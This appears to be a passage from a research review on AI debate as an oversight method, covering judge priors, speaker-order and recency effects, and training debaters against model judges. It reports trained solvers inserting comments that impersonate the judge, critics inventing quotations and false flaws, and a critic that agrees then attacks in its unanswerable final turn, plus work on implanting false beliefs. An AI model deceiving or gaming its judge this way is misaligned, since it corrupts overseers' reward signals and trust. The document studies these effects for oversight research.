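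Rahman and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, its accuracy after debate rose from 69.8% to as much as 78.5%. But its agreement with the matching participant's verdict did not rise; it was 66.1% with a persona and 67.9% without one. This suggests that the prompts did not reproduce the participants' priors, although in consultancy the persona raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

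Research on implanted beliefs helps explain why prompts are a poor substitute for real prior beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 system prompts for each false fact and kept the most convincing one. The prompted model used the false fact in related tasks, but often abandoned it when a second model argued against it for four turns. The model's internal activity also differed between the false fact and things it really knew. Fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents that treated the false fact as true usually produced a belief that survived the argument, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge.

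Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when an ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They trained a model on documents about 10,000 false facts, each paired with a prompt that stated the fact. After training, the model treated new prompted facts as its own knowledge 86% of the time on simple questions, up from 9%, but it still abandoned them when challenged more often than a model trained directly on those facts.

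Assigning a judge a prior in the prompt can make debate look more or less persuasive than it is. The model may drop the prior too easily because it never believed it, or keep it because it is following the prompt. Experimenters who want to know how debate affects a model's real priors would do better to collect many questions that the model gets wrong unprompted, or to train the false belief into the judge.

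### Priors that come from the AI system itself

A judge may have no opinion on a question until the AI system under review answers it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias* by telling people that a model was usually but not always right. In their first experiment, 192 participants each answered four questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, before and after consulting a model that had answered three of the four correctly. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, much as in a one-round debate.

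Judges who read both arguments deferred to the model less. Their odds on its answer grew by a factor of 2.9 on average, compared with 5.0 for the other judges. In an unplanned comparison, they were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Overall, judges who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance, and neither group beat the model's 75%. Reading both sides seems to protect judges from a bad prior, but there are few errors to correct when the prior comes from a source that is usually right.

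The second experiment measured belief at three points, without a debate. The 106 participants each worked through 48 questions, stating a credence at the start, after reading the model's answer, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received the model's suggestions on what to look up, which did not improve their accuracy. After the research, participants in both groups had become more confident in the model's answer, even where it was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

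If a judge weighs evidence correctly and knows what to expect from it, more evidence should on average lower their credence in a wrong answer. The rise in credence therefore points to some error of judgment, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. However, the model may have erred on the same questions where online sources are misleading, so people who had never seen its answer would have gone wrong too. Ten people researched the questions without AI help and averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as everyone else, but that group is too small to show which explanation is right.

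### Which round changed the judge's mind

The middle measurement in that experiment separated the effect of reading the model's answer from the effect of the research that followed. Among participants without the research suggestions, reading the answer multiplied the odds on the correct answer by about 1.5, and the research multiplied them by a further 2.2. The first and last credences alone would have shown only the combined factor of 3.2.

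The single-judge debates in the COVID-19 and science experiments have this limitation because the judges stated no beliefs between rounds. The 19 people who corrected themselves in Carro's experiment may all have done so after the opening speeches, or after the final ones. The 69 who gave the same answer twice may include some who changed their minds and then changed back. The debate may not have caused all of the total change either, since people sometimes revise an answer just because they have had longer to think.

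Asking for a verdict after every round would help, but the verdicts could still mislead. The sceptical judge in the lighthouse example changes sides in round three, although all three rounds supplied equally strong evidence. Someone who saw only the verdicts would attribute the whole change to the last round, and if Ada spoke last, the change would look like a recency effect. Recording the judge's credence after each round would show that it had moved steadily.

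Asking judges for repeated credences can itself encourage recency. Researchers could instead randomly assign judges to stop after one, two or three rounds and give a single credence. If the groups began with similar priors, the differences between them would show how much each round changed credences on average.

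## Language models as judges and the advantage of speaking last

Human judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues seemed to favour the first speaker. When language models judge debates, the last speaker has more often had the advantage. But in most of those debates, the last speaker could also answer everything the opponent had said. When experiments changed only the order of the arguments, the models sometimes preferred the first argument and sometimes the last.

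### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of human debates

An early test used debates from the website debate.org, where visitors voted on who argued more convincingly. For *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Xinyi Liu, Pinxin Liu and Hangfeng He chose 1,300 debates of three to five rounds in which the vote had a clear winner. They balanced the sample so that the sides for (Pro) and against (Con) the motion closed equally often, and so that the closing side had won exactly half the time. A judge who always agreed with the voters would therefore pick the closing side in 50% of the debates.

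GPT-3.5 picked the side that spoke last in 63% to 67% of the debates, depending on how the prompt labelled the two sides. GPT-4 picked it in 53% to 55%, which is much closer to half but still more than chance would easily explain.

Both models were also biased towards whichever answer the prompt listed second. To control for this, the researchers always listed Pro first, so the bias helped Con equally whether Con spoke first or last in the debate. They measured the bias separately by shuffling the two options while leaving the debates unchanged. With the labels A and B, this changed 111 of GPT-3.5's verdicts, 86 of them towards Pro, which was no longer always listed first. Swapping the labels "1" and "−1" between the sides had a much larger effect, changing 589 verdicts, nearly half of the total.

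The balanced sample may itself favor closers. In a larger set of 6,058 debates, the voters chose the closing side 68% of the time, perhaps because closers can answer every opposing speech and so argue better more often. If so, a sample in which closers win only half the time contains unusually many debates where the closer argued better but lost the vote. Even an unbiased judge would then side with closers more than half the time. GPT-4 sided with closers in only about 54% of the same debates, so this effect could account for GPT-4's preference but hardly for all of GPT-3.5's.

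Liu, Liu and He compared separate debates with different closing speakers and did not reorder the speeches within a debate, so their result combines any recency effect with the last-mover advantage.

### Second speakers in AI debates

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested speaking order with AI debaters on 145 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. The researchers started with 300 questions and dropped those on which any debater changed its answer when the question was reworded.

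Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated in all six possible pairings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. The debaters spoke in sequence, and each had three turns of about 200 words. Each pair held 290 debates, two on each question. The models swapped speaking order for the second debate so that a stronger model could not make one place in the order look better than the other.

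If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of the 290 debates, and would win 162 or more only about 3% of the time. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won significantly more than half. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates. A mismatch like this leaves less room for an order effect, because when one model usually wins whether it speaks first or second, each position gets about the same number of wins.

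The second debater's extra rebuttal could explain this result, and so could a judge that overweights recent text. The way the debaters got their answers could also explain it, regardless of speaking order.

Before each debate, the opener read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the opener's own beliefs, and chose which answer to defend. In their example, a model that put duty above retribution had to persuade a vindictive judge who liked vigilante justice. Openers often adapted by defending the answer they had earlier rejected, which left the second debater with the answer the opener believed. But the researchers had told the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective. If it shared the opener's original belief, it would have favoured the second debater's answer regardless of speaking order.

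The judge did have firm preferences. On average, it chose the same answer in 85.9% of the sequential debates on a given question. The figure was 84.5% in simultaneous debates, where the researchers had each model argue both answers and swapped the order of the speeches, so order cannot be the main source of these preferences. Suppose the judge picks its preferred answer 86% of the time regardless of order. If the first debater defends the other answer in 60% of debates, the second debater will win 57% of all debates, which is enough to be statistically significant with 290 debates.

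The second-speaker advantage in this experiment is therefore weaker evidence of recency than it first appears. Carro and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could compare how often the same answer won when its defender spoke first versus second. The simultaneous debates could also help, but the published analysis averages results across their two orders, so the size of any position bias is unknown.

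The experiment also cannot show how much harm the second speaker's advantage did, because a moral dilemma has no correct answer to compare with the judge's verdict.

### Reversing arguments that don't answer each other

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied a setting where neither side could reply. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales, and the real judges had disagreed in every case. Language models wrote an argument for each party without seeing the opposing argument. Twenty model judges then decided the cases, though some were the same model with a different amount of reasoning.

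To test for order effects, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials where GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1. This changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. A changed verdict could mean that the judge chose the first party both times or the second party both times. The last two columns below separate these cases, using each judge's overall rate of choosing the first party.

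| Judge | Verdicts changed | Chose the first party both times | Chose the second party both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 9% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 22% | 2% | 20% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24% | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 31% | 23% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 35% | 3% | 32% |
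| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 30% | 28% |

GPT-5-nano changed its verdict about half the time, as would be expected by chance. Mistral Small and Claude Haiku consistently favored the second party, while DeepSeek Reasoner and Qwen3-8B tended to favor the first. In the published results, seven of the 20 judges had a statistically significant bias, five toward the second party and two toward the first.

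That count is probably too low, because the significance test included verdicts where the same party won in both orders, which don't show whether a judge favors the party that comes first or second. About 18 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 21 changed verdicts went to whichever party came second. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, yet the published test did not find a significant preference.

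But some verdicts would have changed even without a reversal, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. When Suttle and Lillis supplied only the facts of a case, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs could disagree in up to 15% of cases, so the changes in 11% of its verdicts may have nothing to do with order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time. Its inconsistency would explain changes in at most 6% of cases, far fewer than the 18% observed.

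Because the arguments were independent, the last-mover advantage cannot explain these preferences. They must come from recency or position bias in the judges. The experiment can't separate the two, since the parties' names moved together with their arguments. It does show that only some models tend to side with the later argument.

### An objection as a follow-up message

A judge can receive a whole debate at once or one speech at a time, perhaps giving a provisional verdict before the next speech. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied a similar difference outside debate. They asked eight language models multiple-choice questions and, for each model, picked out cases where another model had answered differently. In one setup, after the model had answered, they sent it the other model's answer and full reasoning as the user's next message. In the other, they showed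 it both answers together in a new conversation and asked which was more accurate.

On average, the models accepted the objection 56% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 44% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, with 86% against 57%. GPT-4o mini accepted the objection less often as a follow-up (38%) than in the side-by-side comparison (46%).

Accuracy changed much less than the verdicts did. When the objection came as a follow-up, models abandoned 45% of their correct answers, compared with 31% when it appeared side by side with the original answer. But they also corrected more of their mistakes, 66% compared with 56%. If half the original answers are right, as was roughly true here, these rates give a final accuracy of about 61% for follow-ups and 62% for side-by-side comparison.

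The gap can't be attributed to recency alone, because the follow-up also came from a user who disagreed with the model. A user who wrote only that the answer "should be" a certain letter, without giving reasons, succeeded 84.5% of the time. A message with the full reasoning, at the same point in the conversation, succeeded only 56% of the time. Unlike recency, a tendency to defer to confident users would explain why the bare assertion did better.

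In a comparable test in the legal study, the judges first decided a case from the facts alone, then received an argument for the opposite verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% of the time when it was given only the argument, but 55% of the time when the conversation also contained its earlier verdict. Including the earlier verdict had the opposite effect on DeepSeek Reasoner, which changed its verdict 46% of the time instead of 74%, and on GPT-5.1, which did so 11% of the time instead of 17%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a habit of agreeing with the user that training for helpfulness can encourage.

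Asking a debate judge for a verdict after every turn could therefore make the swings larger in some models and smaller in others. Researchers can't assume that the step-by-step effects found in human judges will apply to language models.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A judge that keeps stating verdicts also builds up a record of them. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether such a record affects later judgments. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, online comments were appropriate and meals were healthy. They answered either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments about other items.

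The earlier judgments changed a model's most common answer in 15% of the combinations of model, item and history. The average shift was about five percentage points and was no larger after 50 judgments than after five. Shifts were roughly twice as large on items where the model's answers had varied in a new conversation as on items where it had always given the same answer.

The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", but in a closer look at the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B both became more likely to begin their answer with "yes", whether the earlier verdicts were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

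Temkit also tested for recency by placing five negative verdicts at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread through it, with balanced verdicts in the other 45 turns. Placement made no detectable difference, with average shifts of 0.36, 0.39 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. Temkit concludes that neither primacy nor recency explains the effect. However, a fully balanced history of 50 verdicts shifted the same two models by 0.30 and 0.45 on the same items, so the five negative verdicts may have added nothing. If so, moving them could not have revealed a recency effect.

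The earlier verdicts concerned unrelated items, so these results are most relevant to a judge that handles many debates in one conversation. A judge of a single debate would see its own earlier verdicts on the same question, which could affect it differently.

### Evidence in sequence and group discussions

Newer models tested on plain evidence, without debaters, did not show a general preference for the latest item. Igoe and colleagues found small or no order effects in frontier models, while both modes of Qwen3 and two versions of a model called Ibis0 responded most strongly to a telling result when it came first. Letting Qwen3 reason in writing reduced this primacy effect by 0.49 decibans. That is less than three percentage points at a credence of 50%, and effects this small would decide only very close debates.

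*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a standard statistical method as both estimated an unknown function from a growing set of observations. The order of the observations did not affect the statistical method's final state, but it could change the language model's final estimates. This result does not show that the language model gives later observations more weight.

Speaking first was an advantage in a different kind of debate, which had no separate judge. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had a stronger model and two copies of a weaker one discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then took the majority's answer. Across ten combinations of models and four sets of questions, when the stronger model spoke after the weaker ones, it had less influence and the group was less accurate.

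In such a group, an early speaker can win the others over before they have formed their own answers. Debaters with assigned answers aren't free to change them, and may even grow more confident of winning as they argue. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found that models' average confidence rose from 73% to 83% over three rounds. The first-speaker advantage is therefore a greater concern for a panel of model judges who discuss their verdict than for the debaters.

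Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which the models wrote their views independently. The researchers changed only the order of the views in the text that the models then read, and later views had more influence. So an early speaker may benefit by shaping what others say next, while a model that reads everything at once still gives more weight to the text that comes last.

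Some researchers use "recency bias" differently, to mean a model's preference for sources with newer dates. A judge with that bias would trust a report from 2026 over one from 2019 even if it read the newer report first. Such findings don't help determine who should speak last, although a debater could exploit the bias by quoting the newest source available.

### Possible causes inside the models

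Most current language models are causal decoders, which process each word using only the words before it. When such a model judges a debate, its internal representation of Ben's reply can include how well the reply answers Ada's earlier speech, but its representation of her speech cannot include how well that speech withstands the reply. This could give later speeches an advantage, but none of the experiments above tested this directly.

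Another proposed cause is uneven attention. Temkit summarises earlier research which found that language models use the beginning and end of a long text more than the middle. Chowdhury argues that this pattern follows from the design of causal decoders and is present even before training. In a three-round debate that Ada opens and Ben closes, the pattern would favour her first speech and his last over the four in between. It doesn't predict whether Ada or Ben would benefit more, and it doesn't apply when there are only two arguments, because neither is in the middle.

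Related models can favor different positions, so a model's design can't fully explain the bias, and size or training must also affect it. In the legal cases, Qwen3-32B with reasoning chose the party presented second in both orders 22% of the time and the party presented first only 3% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, mostly favored the party presented first.

A model might also learn to expect the last speaker to win if it was trained on many debates like those on debate.org, where voters chose the closing side about two-thirds of the time. This would look like a recency effect, but it would depend on the model recognising the text as a debate. Researchers could test this by showing a judge the same arguments as a debate and as unconnected notes, in both orders each time. If the judge preferred the later argument only in the debate version, a learned expectation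 would be a better explanation than uneven attention.

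## What additional rounds do to the judge's accuracy

If the last speaker benefits because nobody can answer, an additional round may help by allowing a reply. It lets the honest debater expose one more false claim, but it also gives the dishonest debater another chance to make one and the judge more text to follow. Rounds after the first made little difference to accuracy when the debaters had not been trained to win. Training teaches debaters to exploit the judge, and the value of an extra turn then depends on the judge, the task and who gets the turn.

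### Longer debates between untrained debaters

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 reading questions from QuALITY. GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters. It wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another copy of the model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Language-model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo remained a good judge in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round.

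Khan's group took this as a sign that dishonest debaters grow more persuasive as a debate goes on, and they partly blamed honest debaters for choosing poor quotations. In their debates with human judges, 67% of the wrong verdicts involved poor quotations from the honest debater, who often repeated an old quotation instead of finding new evidence. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated the candidate speeches, it gave the dishonest debater's speeches a lower chance of winning as the rounds went on. Weaker judges may have seen those speeches differently. They may also have lost track of the argument, since each round could add 300 words, and guessing would have pulled their accuracy toward 50%.

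In consultancy, by contrast, more rounds made judges more accurate. Consultants became less convincing as the judge kept asking questions, and the drop was larger for those defending the wrong answer.

The group used three rounds in its other experiments so that each debater could criticise the opponent in the second round and answer criticism in the third. Of 16 human judges who filled in a survey, none usually decided after the first round, and seven thought that more than three rounds would be useful. People may benefit more from later rounds than language models do, but only language models judged the six-round debates.

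In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debates of one round and three rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater on both sides, and the judges were either weaker models or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The number of rounds had no significant effect on the judges' accuracy. Debaters in a single simultaneous round cannot respond to each other, so the chance to reply did not measurably improve accuracy here.

On many of the tasks Kenton's group tested, there was little for extra rounds to improve. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, even a full debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. The group considered this a mildly negative sign for debate, but thought the result might change if debaters were trained to use later rounds to answer their opponent.

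### When one critique is enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether a judge needs replies. One copy of a strong model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Both then wrote further speeches simultaneously, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening position.

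The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts every solution scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The researchers also read samples of correct verdicts, and the last three columns below show the share in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Checked in consultancy | Checked in full debate | Checked with opening critique only |
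|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% | 25% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, although the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairings, removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the score, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. Debate did not help in the other two pairings, with or without rebuttals.

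In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. These judges ended up within three points of the critic's score. A judge that has already absorbed the critic's assessment has little to gain from more speeches by copies of the same model. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Because the two conditions were either both present or both absent, the experiment cannot show which one matters more.

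The weaker judges checked more often when they saw the rebuttals (31% versus 16%, and 53% versus 25%). The samples were small, and the judges' scores did not improve. Still, a rebuttal may prompt a judge to look at the problem again, even if the judge isn't capable enough to benefit.

The critic also had the last word in the shorter version, and the judges did no worse. The advantage of speaking last may have been harmless because these critics were free to agree with a correct solution and had not learned to win by any means. Most of their mistakes were failures to object to a wrong solution, and they seldom invented objections to a correct one, whereas critics trained to win behave very differently.

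### Training a solver and a critic

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both solver and critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the competition-style test problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

The researchers compared three formats:

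| Format | What the judge reads | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|
| A | Solution | Solver |
| AB | Solution, critique | Critic |
| ABA | Solution, critique, rebuttal | Solver |

The judge's votes determined the rewards, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that users would receive only the solver's first answer, and that the later turns exist to make the training reward more accurate. An extra round is therefore worthwhile if it leads to better solutions, even if nobody would want to read the debate.

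To measure the judge's reliability, the group used the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they have no relation to it. Let TP and TN be the numbers of solutions the judge rightly accepts and rightly rejects, and FP and FN the numbers it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. Then

coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

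Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for a coefficient of 0.69. The solver then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The solver wins 92 verdicts instead of 69, but the judge's coefficient falls to 0.29. The coefficient would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject nearly everything, so it can be used to detect exploitation by either side.

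In format A, the judge's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the solver's reward kept rising. The solver learned, among other tricks, to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These tricks did not become dominant in format AB. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained near that level. A solver trained with the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap to that figure. Kenton's group considers the stability more important than the two-point gain in accuracy. On tasks without known answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they cannot stop training at the right moment.

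The critic may not be the only cause of that stability. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning alone could delay the discovery of tricks. The comparison of peaks also treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

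### Why the critic needed a word limit

The long critiques that won almost every debate in the preliminary runs also sharply reduced the judge's accuracy. Language-model judges had favoured longer text before, as GPT-4-Turbo did when Khan and colleagues told debaters to aim for 100, 200 or 300 words.

The speaking order made this weakness easier to exploit. The critic can read the solution and adapt its attack, while the solver has to write a solution that will survive any attack. In format AB the critic also speaks last, so the solver can't tell the judge that a long list of objections is empty. Untrained judges tend to favour the second speaker in some debates, which would give the critic a further advantage even before it is trained.

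Kenton and colleagues argue that some advantage for the critic is desirable because it forces the solver to produce an overwhelmingly convincing solution. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth. But their critic also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The researchers prompted some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution. Because critics received reward only for rejected solutions, both kinds ended up behaving the same way.

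Peak accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy did not fall. Some errors in a long proof take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic that finds one may still lose the debate.

A separate test suggests that the judge limited the critics more than their lack of knowledge did. The researchers trained critics with the answer key while keeping the solver fixed. Critics learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but they improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. Kenton's group suspects that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critics to learn from it.

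If a critic learns to mislead a judge on one kind of question, the same tricks may easily work on others. The gap between rewards on training problems and new problems was smaller when a model judged the solutions than when they were checked against an answer key. The researchers think this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

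### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton's group expected extra turns to help most when the judge could not solve the problems alone. To create such a judge, they turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. ABA then kept the judge reliable for longest and produced the highest accuracy, followed by AB and then A on both measures.

In format AB, the critic easily swayed the weakened judge. It relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. A judge who cannot check the mathematics has little defence against a made-up quotation, and nobody in this format could correct the critic.

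With a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details, but the debaters did not become more honest. The critic continued to bluff, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations of its own. Training under the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced almost the same accuracy as training under the standard judge with only a critique. Both judges' reliability declined at about the same rate, though the weakened judge's started lower.

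In preliminary runs, the rebuttal did not help the standard judge. Kenton's group thinks this is because the critique alone already kept the judge reliable.

Differences in setup could explain why this result differs from the six-round debates, where weaker judges did worse as the debate got longer. Those debates could add 300 words per round, and nobody had trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. In the training experiment, the third turn was short, and the critic had learned to make false claims that the solver could refute. An extra turn is more likely to help when it answers a specific false claim than when it repeats the case.

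### More turns or the last word

Moving from AB to ABA adds a turn and gives the last word to the solver instead of the critic. The judge might have done better because the solver exposed the critic's bluffs, or because a bias towards the last speaker now favoured the solver, who was usually right. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Giving the critic a fourth turn would help separate the effect of the additional exchange from the effect of having the last word. If the judge remained as reliable as in ABA, the additional exchange probably made the difference, whereas if it became as unreliable as in AB, the solver's last word probably did. Researchers could also have the solver write its closing defence before seeing the critique. The judge would still read the solver last, but the defence could not answer the critic's specific claims, so any remaining benefit would have to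 come from the extra argument or its position.

The closest evidence comes from a concurrent experiment that used easier mathematics problems and also trained debaters against a weaker judge. In Kenton and colleagues' summary, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The critic had the last word in both the two-turn and the four-turn format. In the four-turn format, it learned to agree with the solution at first, then denounce it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The extra exchange did not prevent this, which suggests that the last word matters.

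That comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment differed in several other ways. The critic could write several hundred words per turn, and the debaters were already good at the problems, so there was less for them to learn. The published curves also come from one training run per condition.

The solver improved even though the judge got worse, which is possible if correct solutions still earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a harsher critic lowers these figures to 30% and 10%. If half the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy drops from 75% to 60%. But a correct solution still earns three times as much reward as a wrong one, so the solver has a reason to get the answer right.

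Kenton and colleagues saw a similar result when they told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The solver soon stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, while the critic kept inventing errors. The judge was less reliable than in ordinary debates, but the solver reached about the same peak accuracy. A protocol can therefore produce good solutions while leaving the judge open to manipulation, which is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on the judge's verdicts or the critic's honesty after training.

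### Choosing the most persuasive speeches without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, also compared debates with and without a rebuttal, using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the chance that the solution was correct after reading each combination. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each debater drew several candidates at random and used the one that best served its side.

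A debater that draws n times with replacement from N candidates, and keeps the draw the judge likes best, uses the candidate ranked rth from the bottom with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. With ten draws from 50 solutions, the solver uses the judge's favourite 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. This pushes the solver towards whatever the judge rewards, much as training would, but it can't produce a trick that none of the 50 solutions contains.

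The main experiment covered 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet usually got them wrong. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered their accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the drop, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles. The researchers also gave the solver more room to think, matching the length of the longest debate, but this did not explain the gains.

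The rebuttal had the opposite effect on formal proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The solver won more often, but its chosen solutions were less accurate. The judge had to decide whether a proof would pass the checker without running the checker. The instructions forbade the solver to concede, so it had to defend even faulty proofs. A false assurance that a line is valid may be harder for the judge to spot than a wrong result in a short program. The last word then helps the solver even when its proof is wrong, so letting the solver speak last isn't always safer than letting the critic do so.

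Choosing the most damaging critique instead of a random one did not detectably change overall accuracy, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the strongest critiques contained a numerical counterexample.

In one published transcript, the judge may have done little to check the critiques' calculations. The solution used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching figure. In the simplest test case, the walker starts in the middle of a line of three points and has to visit both ends. This takes five steps on average, one to reach the first end and four more to reach the other, but the formula incorrectly gives six. A weak critique also calculated six and found no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. After a stronger critique calculated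 four and presented this as a counterexample, the judge lowered the chance to 0%. The judge was right to reject the solution, but the calculation that persuaded it was also wrong, because the correct average is five.

Extra critiques may be more useful as independent opinions than as a pool from which to pick the most damaging one. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques had a large effect. Picking the most damaging critiques and rebuttals added little, except on programming problems when the debate included a rebuttal. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to show the judge several separate critiques of the same solution than a longer argument between two debaters.

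## Protocols that change who speaks when

A designer can add turns to change who has the last word, rearrange the turns, or restrict what debaters do with them. Each change addresses only some of the causes of last-speaker success.

| Change | What it removes or cancels | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns | One side's sole right to the last reply | Recency, position bias |
| Order swap | Position bias, extra weight on the last speaker | Unanswered final speeches, extra weight on the last round |
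| Rerun with the speakers reversed | All order effects, on average over the two runs | Errors that both runs share |
| Random starting order | All order effects, on average over many debates | All order effects in any one debate |
| Closing rebuttal for the opener | The second speaker's last word | The opener's new last word, recency |
| No new evidence in final speeches | Late surprises | Late misreadings of old evidence, recency |
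| Equal length limits | The benefit of a longer final speech | All order effects between speeches of equal length |

### Simultaneous turns

Simultaneous turns treat the debaters equally by removing the second speaker's extra reply. Both debaters' final speeches then go unanswered, instead of only the second speaker's, however long the debate is.

When debaters write simultaneously, each reply also comes a round later. In a sequential debate, Ben can attack Ada's opening in round one, and she can defend it in round two. The same exchange takes three rounds if they write simultaneously. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which several models discuss a question, says that simultaneous turns reduce ordering bias but make the outputs harder to reconcile. In a debate, the judge has to reconcile them by matching each reply to a claim from the round before.

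The two unanswered speeches in a simultaneous final round may help one side more than the other. If a bluff shifts the judge's odds toward the dishonest debater by a factor of 3, and an honest closing point shifts them back by only a factor of 2, the round favours the wrong answer by a factor of 1.5. Simultaneous turns also don't remove recency or position bias, because the judge still reads one speech before the other.

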